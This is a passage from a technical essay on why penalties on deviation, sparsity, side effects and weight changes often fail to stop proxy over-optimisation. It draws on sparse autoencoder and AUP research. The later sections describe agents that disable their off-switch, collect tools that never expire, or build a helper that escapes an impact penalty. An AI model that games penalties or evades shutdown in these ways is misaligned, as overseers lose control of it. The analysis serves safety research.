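$$\sum_j \mathrm{Sigmoid}\Big(\ln\alpha_j-\beta\ln\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\Big).$$

The soft L0 penalty doesn't depend on the size of the change, $\delta_j$, so once a gate is open, the change behind it can grow from 1 unit to 1,000 without increasing the penalty.

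The pressure to close the gate also fades as $\ln\alpha$ grows. With the settings above, a gate at $\ln\alpha=0$ is open with probability 0.77, and the expected count has a slope of 0.18 with respect to $\ln\alpha$. At $\ln\alpha=5$ the probability is 0.998 and the slope is 0.002. At $\ln\alpha=10$ the slope is about 0.00001. The penalty for the change is still near its maximum, but gradient descent gets almost no signal that closing the gate would reduce it.

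The gradient from the rest of the objective weakens too. *Movement Pruning* (Sanh, Wolf and Rush, 2020) shows that the gradient through a hard-concrete gate contains the factor $s(1-s)$, which is close to zero when $s$ is close to 0 or 1. The gradient is exactly zero on any draw that step 4 clips. A firmly open gate is therefore slow to respond, even if the change it lets through starts to do harm that the training objective can measure.

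A soft L0 penalty can also do without gates and apply a saturating function directly to the deviation, for example

$$P(d)=\frac{d^2}{d^2+\tau^2}.$$

This is 0 at the reference and approaches 1 for large changes, and a smaller $\tau$ brings it closer to the true count. With $\tau=1$, the penalty is 0.5 for a change of 1, 0.9 for a change of 3 and 0.99 for a change of 10. Its slope at those points is 0.5, 0.06 and 0.002. A system that has drifted a long way therefore already incurs nearly the maximum penalty, and coming part of the way back barely reduces it.

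Sanh and colleagues apply a similar saturating penalty, a sum of sigmoids, to the scores that decide which weights to keep. They also tried an L1 penalty on those scores, which gave similar results but was harder to tune. Saturation may therefore do no harm when choosing weights, but it is a more serious weakness in a penalty meant to limit how far a system strays.

### Ten units of deviation

Suppose a proxy gains 1 point for each unit of deviation, up to 10 units, and nothing after that. The true score rises by 1 point per unit for the first 2 units, then falls by 1 point per unit. The true score therefore peaks at 2 points, at 2 units of deviation, and is −6 at 10 units. The table lists the deviation that maximises each penalised objective.

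| Penalty | Coefficient | Best deviation | Penalised score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 10 | −6 |
| L1 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | −6 |
| L1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | −6 |
| Soft L0, $\tau=1$ | 5 | 10 | 5.05 | −6 |
| Half-squared | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With an L1 coefficient of 0.9, each unit of deviation still brings a net gain of 0.1, so the system deviates by the full 10. At 1.1, each unit brings a net loss, so the system stays where it is. At exactly 1, all deviations from 0 to 10 tie. No L1 coefficient therefore makes the system stop at 2 or any other point in between.

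The L0 penalty deducts the same 5 points for any deviation from the reference, however small or large. Only a penalty above 10 points, the total available gain, would keep the system at the reference.

The marginal half-squared penalty starts at zero and rises with distance, reaching 1 point per unit at a deviation of 1, where the system stops. Small errors in the coefficient also move the stopping point only slightly, since 0.9 stops the system at 1.11 and 1.1 stops it at 0.91. A coefficient of 0.5 would happen to stop it at the true optimum, but a designer could not know this from the proxy.

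Soft L0 is the only penalty in the table under which the outcome depends on where training starts. Gradient ascent from the reference stops at about 0.10 units, because from there until about 1.8 units the penalty rises faster than the proxy. Beyond 1.8 units, the proxy rises faster again, up to 10. A large training step, or a starting point that has already drifted, can put the system past 1.8 units. At 10 units, the penalty rises by about 0.01 per unit, while the proxy rises by 1. A designer who watched only early training could easily conclude that the penalty was working.

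Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar all-or-nothing result for a curved problem. A system chooses $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimise $\cos x$, while a requirement keeps $\sin x$ below some limit. Replacing the requirement with a penalty means minimising $\cos x+c\sin x$. For any $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the system ignores the requirement. For any $c$ above 1, it is at 0, where $\sin x$ is far lower than it needs to be. The solution that just meets the limit lies between these two points, and no value of $c$ produces it.

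In all of these cases, a penalty stops a departure only where the marginal penalty, $\lambda P'(d)$, rises above the proxy's marginal gain, $G'(d)$. Even then, the stopping point may be only a local optimum, as with soft L0, if the marginal gain exceeds the marginal penalty again at larger departures and the total gain from going further outweighs the added penalty.

An L1 penalty adds the same amount for every unit of deviation, so it works only if that amount exceeds the proxy's slope from the start. A half-squared penalty gets steeper as the deviation grows, so if the proxy's slope never exceeds $g$, a penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ limits the deviation to at most $g/\lambda$. But if the proxy's slope also keeps rising, the penalty may not be enough. For example, if a deviation of $d$ gains $d^2$ proxy points over the same ten units, a half-squared penalty with coefficient 1 cancels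 only half the gain, and the system goes all the way to 10.

L1 can be safer than a squared penalty, because the slope of a squared penalty is close to zero near the reference, so it allows a small amount of every change that raises the proxy. If the true score fell by 50 points per unit from the first step, the half-squared penalty would still allow one unit and lose 50 points, while L1 at 1.1 would lose none. Similarly, suppose 1,000 different settings each offer a proxy gain of 0.1 per unit, all of it spurious. L1 with a coefficient of 0.2 blocks every one of them, whereas the half-squared penalty with coefficient 1 lets each setting move by 0.1, for a total proxy gain of 10 points. L1 is therefore better suited to errors that offer many small gains per unit, while a penalty that gets steeper with distance is better suited to an error that offers one large gain per unit.

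### Where an L1 budget goes

With several settings, the penalty also affects which of them change. Suppose the proxy is linear, so that $G(d)=\sum_j g_jd_j$, and the system has an L1 budget $\sum_j|d_j|\le b$. Then

$$\sum_j g_j d_j \;\le\; \max_j|g_j|\,\sum_j|d_j| \;\le\; b\,\max_j|g_j|.$$

The system reaches this maximum by using the entire budget on the setting with the steepest proxy slope. Under an L2 budget, $\sum_jd_j^2\le b^2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best changes are instead proportional to the slopes, $d_j=b\,g_j/\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}$, so every setting with a nonzero slope moves a little.

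Consider four settings with proxy slopes of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The true slopes of the last three match the proxy, but the true slope of the first is −2. With an L1 budget of 2, the optimiser moves only the first setting, so the proxy score rises by 2 and the true score falls by 4. With an L2 budget of 1, it moves the first setting by 0.54 and each of the others by 0.49, which is the same total movement of about 2. The proxy score then rises by 1.85 and the true score rises by 0.23. The L1 budget therefore yields 0.15 points more proxy score than the L2 budget, but about 4.2 points less true score.

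Putting the whole L1 budget into the setting with the steepest proxy slope is risky, because error may account for some or all of the steepness. It can still be the better choice. Suppose there are 1,000 settings, and both the true slopes and the errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of the steepest proxy slope is then genuine. Putting all the movement there gains about 2.4 points of true score per unit moved, compared with about 0.9 for movement in proportion to the proxy slopes. The L1 budget does badly when a few errors are much larger than the rest, because the largest error then determines where the whole budget goes.

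A policy's average proxy score is always linear in its output probabilities, so an L1 limit on those probabilities has the same effect as it does with a linear proxy. The system moves probability from the outputs with the lowest proxy scores to a single output with the highest score.

The earlier exploit has a reference probability of 0.0001, a proxy score of 100 and, like everything else, a true score of 0. A limit of 0.1 on the L1 distance lets the system raise the exploit's probability to 5.01%, about five hundred times the reference level. A penalty does no better unless it is large enough to prevent any shift towards the exploit. Moving one unit of probability to the exploit changes the L1 distance by 2, so it adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty and 100 points to the proxy score. At $\lambda=49$ the best policy uses the exploit every time, and at $\lambda=51$ it stays with the reference.

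### Finding a coefficient that works

Jumps like the one between 0.9 and 1.1 also occur in real training runs. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier with hard-concrete gates and varied the L0 coefficient. More than 80% of the gates stayed active as the coefficient varied over several orders of magnitude, then the share dropped suddenly to less than 40%. A designer who wanted 60% would have had to find a coefficient within that drop, and the researchers note that in problems like these, some levels may be impossible to reach with any coefficient.

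The alternative is to fix the level and let the coefficient adjust during training. If $D(d)$ is the current distance and $b$ the limit, each update sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(D(d)-b)\big).$$

The coefficient, now called a multiplier, rises while the system is over the limit and falls while it is under, at a rate set by the learning rate $\eta$. Gallego-Posada and colleagues reached their target levels reliably with this method after adding a rule that resets the multiplier to zero as soon as the system meets the limit. Without this reset, the multiplier stays high after a long violation and removes more gates than necessary.

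Ramirez and colleagues compared a fixed penalty coefficient with a multiplier adjusted during training. Their test was a small classification task in which the model's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed coefficients across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as learning rates for the multiplier, 15 hit the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed coefficient that worked, but each attempt requires a full training run.

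An adjustable coefficient can't by itself fix a penalty that grows by the same amount with each unit. Suppose the ten-unit system has a limit of 3 units and an L1 penalty whose multiplier has a learning rate of 0.01, and the system fully adapts after every update. While the multiplier is below 1, the system stays at 10 units and the multiplier rises by 0.07 per update. Once the multiplier passes 1, the system jumps to 0 and the multiplier falls by 0.03 per update. The system therefore spends about 30% of its time at 10 units and 70% at 0. Its average deviation is 3, so a log of averages would show it meeting the limit, although it is never at 3 units. Its average true score is −1.8, while a system that stayed at 3 units would score 1.

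Ramirez and colleagues report the same failure on their curved problem, where the plain multiplier update doesn't converge. A PI controller, a standard device in control engineering, does work. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) adapted it for this purpose in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*. The plain update only adds up past violations. The controller adds a second term, proportional to a running average of recent violations, so the multiplier starts to fall as soon as the system begins to comply. In an L0 experiment by Sohrabi and colleagues, this removed the overshoot that the plain update caused. According to Ramirez and colleagues, the controller is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on the squared violation. It therefore works by making the marginal penalty rise with the violation, which the L1 penalty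 does not do.

Multipliers have their own tuning problems. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) used hard-concrete gates and multipliers to remove parts of BERT, a small language model, while gradually raising the target share to be removed. Changing the learning rate by even a factor of 3 made training unstable. When the multipliers' learning rate was too low, pruning removed almost nothing until the target reached about 15%, then overshot the target, and the model lost much of its performance. When the rate was too high, the model had too little time to settle at the levels in between.

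*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) uses a much simpler controller for sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations through a few active features. The controller has a target L0 count but applies an L1 penalty. After each step, it raises the L1 coefficient by 0.1% if too many features are active and lowers it by the same percentage if too few are. Karvonen found this stable and effective. However, it controls only the number of active features, and a system can meet a target count with a few very large values.

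The L1 penalty is also difficult to use in practice because it has a kink at zero, where the unwanted changes are supposed to end up. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2023) applied plain gradient descent to a standard regression problem with an L1 penalty, and it never reached a solution with exact zeros. Their remedy is to write each value as a product, $v=uw$, and use the penalty $\kappa(u^2+w^2)$ instead. For a given $v$, this penalty is smallest when $u$ and $w$ have the same size, where it equals $2\kappa|v|$. For example, a value of 4 splits into 2 and 2, giving a penalty of $8\kappa$. The new objective is smooth if the original one is, and Ziyin and Wang prove that it creates no new bad solutions. But its minimum over $u$ and $w$ is still an L1 penalty, so the ten-unit system would still go to 10 at an L1 coefficient of 0.9 and stay at 0 at 1.1.

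These sparsity experiments show how the penalties behave in training, but they don't test whether a penalty stops a system from exploiting a proxy. Most of them penalise weights, gates or features that differ from zero. *Parametric PDE Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable L0-Sparse Polynomial Policies* (2024) does the same for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with hard-concrete gates on the policy's coefficients. This favours a simple policy whether or not it resembles a trusted one. For example, a driving policy with every coefficient at zero would incur no penalty, even though it would never brake.

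## Systems that lower the penalty without meeting its purpose

Designers add a sparsity penalty to get a controller simple enough to understand, but the training objective includes only the penalty's numerical value, so a policy that never brakes can still have the lowest possible penalty. The penalty is therefore also a proxy, and training can over-optimise it as it can the proxy reward. Among behaviours that earn the same proxy reward, training favours the one with the lowest measured penalty, even if that behaviour does nothing to serve the penalty's purpose.

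Two lines of research show in detail that systems can lower a penalty without meeting its purpose. Interpretability researchers penalise a network for the number of features it uses to describe another network's activations, and safety researchers penalise an agent for its side effects on its surroundings.

### What a sparse autoencoder is for

A language model turns each word into a long list of activations, and a single activation usually responds to many unrelated things. A common theory is that the model stores each concept as a direction, a pattern across the whole list, and that only a few concepts are present at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose activations might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

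A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions without any labels. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into a list of strengths $f_i$, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from the strengths:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, or feature, and $b$ is a constant offset. There are many more features than activations, so the decoder could rebuild $x$ easily if all of them were active at once. To prevent this, training minimises

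$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,$$

which is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the strengths. The strengths are never negative, so their sum is their L1 norm.

Researchers want features that match the concepts the model uses, but they can't measure this directly. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues say they have no gold standard for the quality of a set of features, so they use the training loss as a proxy. In that loss, a low count of active features stands in for having found the right concepts, and the L1 norm stands in for the count because the count has no useful gradient.

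### Weaker features at the same count

Suppose an input contains one concept with strength 2 and the autoencoder has a feature that points in exactly the right direction. With $\lambda = 1$, training chooses the strength $x$ that minimises

$$(x-2)^2+|x|.$$

The slope is $2(x-2)+1$ for positive $x$, so the minimum is at 1.5. Reporting the correct strength of 2 would give a loss of 2, while reporting 1.5 gives 1.75. One feature is active in both cases, so reporting 1.5 makes the description less accurate without making it sparser. This is the soft-thresholding described in the previous section, which interpretability researchers call shrinkage.

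Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure shrinkage with a ratio $\gamma$, defined so that dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ would minimise the squared error. An unbiased autoencoder has $\gamma = 1$, and the example above has $\gamma = 0.75$. In their experiments on a small language model, ordinary autoencoders had $\gamma$ below 1, and it fell further as the L1 coefficient rose. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that shrinkage distorts the rebuilt activations and can make the language model perform worse when they replace the originals.

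An even easier way to lower the L1 penalty is to rescale each feature. If the encoder divides a feature's strength by 100 and the decoder makes the matching direction 100 times longer, their product stays the same. For example, a feature with strength 2 and a direction of length 1 becomes one with strength 0.02 and a direction of length 100. Its penalty falls by 99%, but the reconstruction and the number of active features don't change.

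Researchers have known about this loophole since at least 2013, when *Saturating Auto-Encoders* recommended fixing every decoder direction at length 1. The alternative is to multiply each strength by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty. Both repairs work because a change of units no longer affects the penalty.

The loophole can reopen if developers also train small adapters inside the language model, upstream of the autoencoder. Karvonen notes that these adapters can "cheat" by making more features active. The number of active features has no gradient, so training doesn't discourage the increase. TopK autoencoders, which fix the number at exactly $K$, don't have this problem.

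### Gates, thresholds and soft counts

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated autoencoder uses one path to select the active features and another to estimate their strengths, whereas an ordinary encoder does both together. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path, so it no longer pulls down the strengths. An extra loss term trains the first path to be useful for reconstruction, using a frozen copy of the decoder so that the penalty doesn't bias the decoder's directions.

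This brings $\gamma$ back to about 1. At typical settings, the gated version needs about half as many active features to reconstruct about as well. But when Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained L1 autoencoder and corrected just the strengths, they recovered only a small part of this improvement. Apparently the L1 penalty had also led training to worse directions, which rescaling could not repair.

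It is less clear whether people understand the gated features better. Raters scored 342 features from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable) without knowing which design had produced them. The gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replace the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active features. Their JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature a threshold, sets any strength below it to zero and leaves any strength above it unchanged. For a single input, a small change in the threshold almost never changes the count, so there is no gradient. The average count over many inputs does change smoothly, because some strengths always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from the strengths in a narrow window around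 the threshold.

On Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, JumpReLU gave more faithful reconstructions than the gated design at every level of sparsity tested. It also produced more features that are active on over 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words), and these tended to be harder to interpret. Fewer than 80 of the 131,000 features were this active.

Soft L0 penalties had a similar difficulty. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off at 1 for strong features. In the one-feature example, $(x-2)^2+\tanh x$ has its minimum at about 1.96, so the shrinkage nearly disappears. But the penalty produced many features that were active very often, and raising the coefficient didn't remove them. The team had no firm explanation and put the idea aside. A later update combines the tanh penalty with JumpReLU, weights it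 by the length of each direction, and adds a small penalty on features that fall below their threshold.

### Feature absorption

All these variants make the penalty a better measure of the count, without improving how well the count indicates whether the features are right.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this with spelling, where the right answer is known. They looked in the smaller Gemma 2 2B for features that detect a word's first letter. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect), but it did not activate on the word "short".

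A feature specific to "short" was active instead, and it had absorbed the information about the first letter. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main S feature's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly the same amount. Switching it off reduced the model's ability to identify the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

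Absorption lowers the penalty when one concept always comes with another. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. If each feature represented only its own concept, the word "short" would activate both. The autoencoder can instead store the sum of the two directions in the "short" feature and leave the "starts with S" feature off for that word.

| For the word "short" | Two separate features | Absorbed into one |
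|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active features | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty, directions of length 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

When both concepts are present, absorption gives an L1 penalty of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, because the combined direction is scaled down to length 1 and its strength has to grow to compensate. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the general concept is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Absorption then lowers the average L1 penalty for the pair from 0.30 to about 0.27, and the average count from 0.30 to 0.25. In this example, at least, penalising the count directly removes shrinkage but favours absorption more strongly than the L1 penalty does.

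Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. Most used JumpReLU, but the few L1 and TopK autoencoders they trained showed it too. Absorption was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active features. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, since they counted only cases where the main feature was completely off and a single other feature had clearly taken its place.

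Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm, for example for deceptive behaviour. The feature may look right on every example a researcher inspects and still fail to activate in some particular kind of case. Changing the penalty's units could not help, because a loss that penalised absorption would have to include the fact that "short" is an instance of "starts with S", and the autoencoder is meant to discover such facts. *Tree SAE* (2026) still lists absorption among the field's problems, together with feature splitting, in which an autoencoder learns "comma" and "question mark" but no general feature for punctuation. Splitting gets worse as the autoencoder gets larger.

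### Wrong features at the wrong count

A designer might accept some absorption and set the number of active features directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this number matters more than most researchers had assumed. They built artificial activations from 50 known directions, with 11 present on average, and trained an autoencoder that could use only 5 at a time. They compared it with an autoencoder that had all the correct directions but the same limit of 5.

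The autoencoder with the correct directions had a mean squared error of 4.88. The trained one had an error of 2.73, 44% lower, although its features mixed several true directions. If two concepts often occur together and there is room for only one feature, a feature that includes some of both will reconstruct the input better on average. Concepts that rarely occur together also mix, but with a negative sign, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example of a French poetry feature with a negative Harry Potter component.

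A small error in the count is enough to cause this. In a smaller model with 5 directions, of which 2 are present on average, training began at the exact right answer with the limit set at 1.8, and moved away from that answer. The paper also proves that, when the limit is too low, the correct features aren't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active features. At any number below the true one, the correct autoencoder would have a higher error than an incorrect one, so a method that found exactly the right features would look like a failure.

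Starting with too low a limit is also hard to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with a limit of 20 and lowered it to the correct 11 during training, the autoencoder still learned the right features, but many features stayed wrong when they began at 2 and raised it to 11.

Nobody knows the true number of active features for real language models, but the average overlap between pairs of learned directions has been proposed as a diagnostic. In the artificial data, this overlap is lowest at the true number. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rises sharply below about 200 active features, and the features also recognise known concepts best at around 200. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100.

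The diagnostic is better at ruling out a low count than at finding the right one. In one Gemma layer, the overlap hardly changes over a wide range of counts. At 750 active features, some features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so there may be no single correct number. A low overlap also can't prove that the features are right, because any set of perpendicular directions has zero overlap, whether or not they correspond to anything in the model. Adding the overlap to the training loss would probably make the directions perpendicular and achieve little else.

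### Penalising side effects

An agent can do damage that its reward function doesn't account for. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. Correcting the reward afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), relies on the fact that broken equipment makes many different goals harder to achieve. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which needn't include the correct one. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

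$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator is the L1 distance between what the agent could achieve after acting and after doing nothing. The denominator turns this into a proportion. Suppose the agent could earn 50 points on each of two goals after doing nothing, and 40 and 45 after pushing a crate. The penalty is then $\lambda \times 15/100 = 0.15\lambda$.

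Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. The agent usually earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. The evaluation subtracts 2 points if the agent causes a particular side effect, but the agent never observes this deduction. In one world, a crate blocks the direct route. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent pushes the crate into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and scores −1. The AUP agent reaches the goal without trapping the crate and scores 1.

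Each auxiliary goal assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, and none referred to crates. The standard setting used 30 goals, but 5 were enough. This suggests that very different goals depend on many of the same conditions, at least in worlds this small.

The coefficient $\lambda$ still needs careful tuning. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and incurs the full penalty of $\lambda$. At the standard $\lambda = 0.67$, finishing yields a net 0.33 points, and if $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering $\lambda$ until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that this gives no principled way to meet a chosen safety target and no guarantee about how often the agent will violate it. AUP also requires the agent to learn a value function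 for every auxiliary goal.

### What the agent's effects are compared with

Much of AUP's success depends on details of the comparison. Turner and colleagues changed those details one at a time. They also tested relative reachability, an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues (2018), which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than if it had never acted.

| Method | Comparison | What went wrong |
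|---|---|---|
| AUP, starting state | The world at the start | Blocks a moving pallet; disables its off-switch |
| AUP, inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Puts a rescued vase back in danger |
| Relative reachability | The same, counting only losses | Puts the vase back; disables its off-switch |
| AUP, losses only | Doing nothing from now on | Disables its off-switch |
| AUP, no look-ahead | Doing nothing at this step | Disables its off-switch |
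| Full AUP | Doing nothing from now on, nine steps ahead | Nothing in these five worlds |

A penalty for differences from the starting state also covers changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The agent can lower this penalty by preventing these changes, for example by blocking a pallet that was already on its way to a person.

Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this but causes the vase problem. The agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase adds to the penalty at every later step. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can minimise the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability passes this test if it doesn't discount states that take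 longer to reach.

At each step, full AUP compares acting now with doing nothing from then on. Once the vase is saved, it is part of the baseline, so keeping it adds no penalty. This solves the problem in the vase world, but the penalty then gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself when it should.

Suppose a robot opens a tap to fill a bucket, and the floor will flood unless someone closes the tap. The look-ahead includes the flood, so opening the tap incurs a penalty of, say, 0.3. Once the bucket is full, doing nothing leads to a flood, so closing the tap counts as another departure and incurs a further 0.3. The robot therefore leaves the tap running. Comparing outcomes with a world in which the robot had never acted would have favoured closing the tap.

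The formula contains no information about which effects the designers wanted, so a rule that stops the agent from undoing a rescue can also stop it from cleaning up its own mess. None of the five worlds tests whether an agent will do this cleanup.

### Opportunities that don't expire

In the off-switch world, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Penalising only losses in ability doesn't discourage disabling the switch, because avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can achieve. AUP therefore penalises gains as well.

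Without look-ahead, even the penalty on gains is far too small. Turner and colleagues explain this with a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249. The measured change is therefore 1 point, although shutdown would lose the agent all 250. Looking nine steps ahead fixes this, because by then an agent that did nothing has been shut down.

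But this works only because the opportunity expires. Suppose that a powerful tool stays within reach indefinitely and yields 1 point per step once the agent has it. The agent could still pick it up after nine idle steps, so the attainable total again changes by about 1 point in 250 if the agent takes it now. An agent could collect many such tools with very little penalty.

### Acting through a second agent

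AUP also measures only what the agent itself could achieve. Suppose the agent can build a helper that pursues the main goal, ignores the agent's orders and leaves the agent exactly as able to pursue each auxiliary goal as before. Every $Q_i$ then stays the same, so the penalty for building the helper is zero, even if the helper later rearranges the whole factory. The agent can then stay idle, which AUP never penalises. Relative reachability has the same gap if it considers only the states the agent itself can reach.

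The agents in Turner and colleagues' experiments could only move in four directions or stay still, so the results give no evidence about this strategy. Banning helpers would require a definition that covers a computer program, a modified machine and perhaps a persuaded employee.

A more promising fix is to base the penalty on what the people nearby could still achieve. The agent would then incur a large penalty if they were locked out of the factory, whoever locked them out. But the designer would need a model of what people can do and a list of the goals that matter to them, and the agent could still cause damage that doesn't affect any goal on the list.

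## Penalties on changes to weights and activations

A penalty on changes to a network's weights, unlike a penalty on side effects, requires no model of the agent's surroundings. The developer saves a copy of the weights before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), subtracts it from the current weights and penalises the difference. The measurement is exact and takes almost no compute.

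Language models often behave quite differently after small changes to their weights, although penalties on weight changes are meant to keep a network's behaviour close to what it was before.

### Staying near the starting weights

Write $\theta_0$ for the starting weights, $\theta_0+\delta$ for the new ones and $L$ for the training loss on the new task. If the task is to earn a proxy reward, $L$ is minus that reward. The main methods are:

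| Method | Training minimises | Left unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Diff pruning | $L(\theta_0+\delta)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_0$ | The size of each change |
| L2 distance to the start | $L(\theta_0+\delta)+\lambda\sum_j\delta_j^2$ | The number of weights that change |
| Elastic weight consolidation | $L(\theta_0+\delta)+\lambda\sum_jF_j\delta_j^2$ | Changes to weights with $F_j$ near zero |
| Masked update | $L(\theta_0+\delta)$, with $\delta_j=0$ outside a chosen set | The size of changes inside the set |
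| Low-rank update | $L(\theta_0+\delta)$, with each matrix's change equal to a product $BA$ of two thin matrices | The size and number of changes |

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, Guo, Rush and Kim (2020) attach a hard-concrete gate, the soft L0 device described earlier, to each component of $\delta$. After training, they keep the largest changes, up to 0.5% of the weights, reset the rest to zero and train the kept changes further. In their best version, the changes within each matrix also share a gate, so training tends to drop them together. On BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, this version averaged 80.6 on a standard set of language tasks, the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

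Guo and colleagues wanted to save storage by letting a developer keep one copy of the model and a small file of changes for each task. The result is less encouraging for safety, because if changing 0.5% of the weights is enough to learn these tasks fully, a limit at that level may also let the model learn an exploit.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation in 2017 to stop networks forgetting earlier tasks. It multiplies the penalty for changing each weight $j$ by a factor $F_j$, which estimates how strongly that weight affects the network's output probabilities. $F_j$ is the average squared slope of an output's log-probability with respect to the weight, computed on data from the earlier task.

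The usual low-rank method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-1 update has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and a rank-8 update has 65,536. But the product $BA$ generally changes all 16.8 million weights, and the rank doesn't limit the size of those changes.

### Stability and generalisation bounds

In *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove two results about fine-tuning that changes at most a share $p$ of the weights. They also treat LoRA as sparse by counting only the entries in the added matrices.

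Their first result is about stability, which is how much the loss on a training example changes if one removes that example and trains again. With $n$ examples, the average change is at most

$$\frac{2\rho^2}{\big(\Lambda_{\min}+2(1-p)\big)\,n}.$$

Here $\rho$ limits how fast the loss on any example can change as the weights move, and $\Lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature of the training loss at the solution. The proof assumes that removing one example moves the solution only a short distance.

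A smaller $p$ lowers the bound, but not by much once $p$ is small. If $\Lambda_{\min}$ is zero, cutting the share of changed weights from 50% to 0.5% roughly halves the bound. Cutting the share from 0.5% to 0.005% lowers the bound by only about 0.5%.

The second result limits how much worse the model does on new examples from the same source. For some constant $C$, and with probability $1-\epsilon$, the loss on new examples exceeds the training loss by at most

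$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n\epsilon}\Big(C^2+\frac{24\,C\rho^2}{\Lambda_{\min}+2(1-p)}\Big)}.$$

Both results bound overfitting, which is a separate problem from over-optimisation. Neither inequality bounds how much the model's behaviour changes, because neither compares the new model's outputs with the old model's.

### One weight out of seven billion

An edit to a single weight is a striking counterexample to the hope. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, to zero. They compared this with setting the 7,000 largest other weights to zero. The table below reports perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely words.

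| Edit to Llama-7B | Weights changed | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Remove the super weight | 1 | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Remove 7,000 other large weights | 7,000 | 6.08 | 69.2% |

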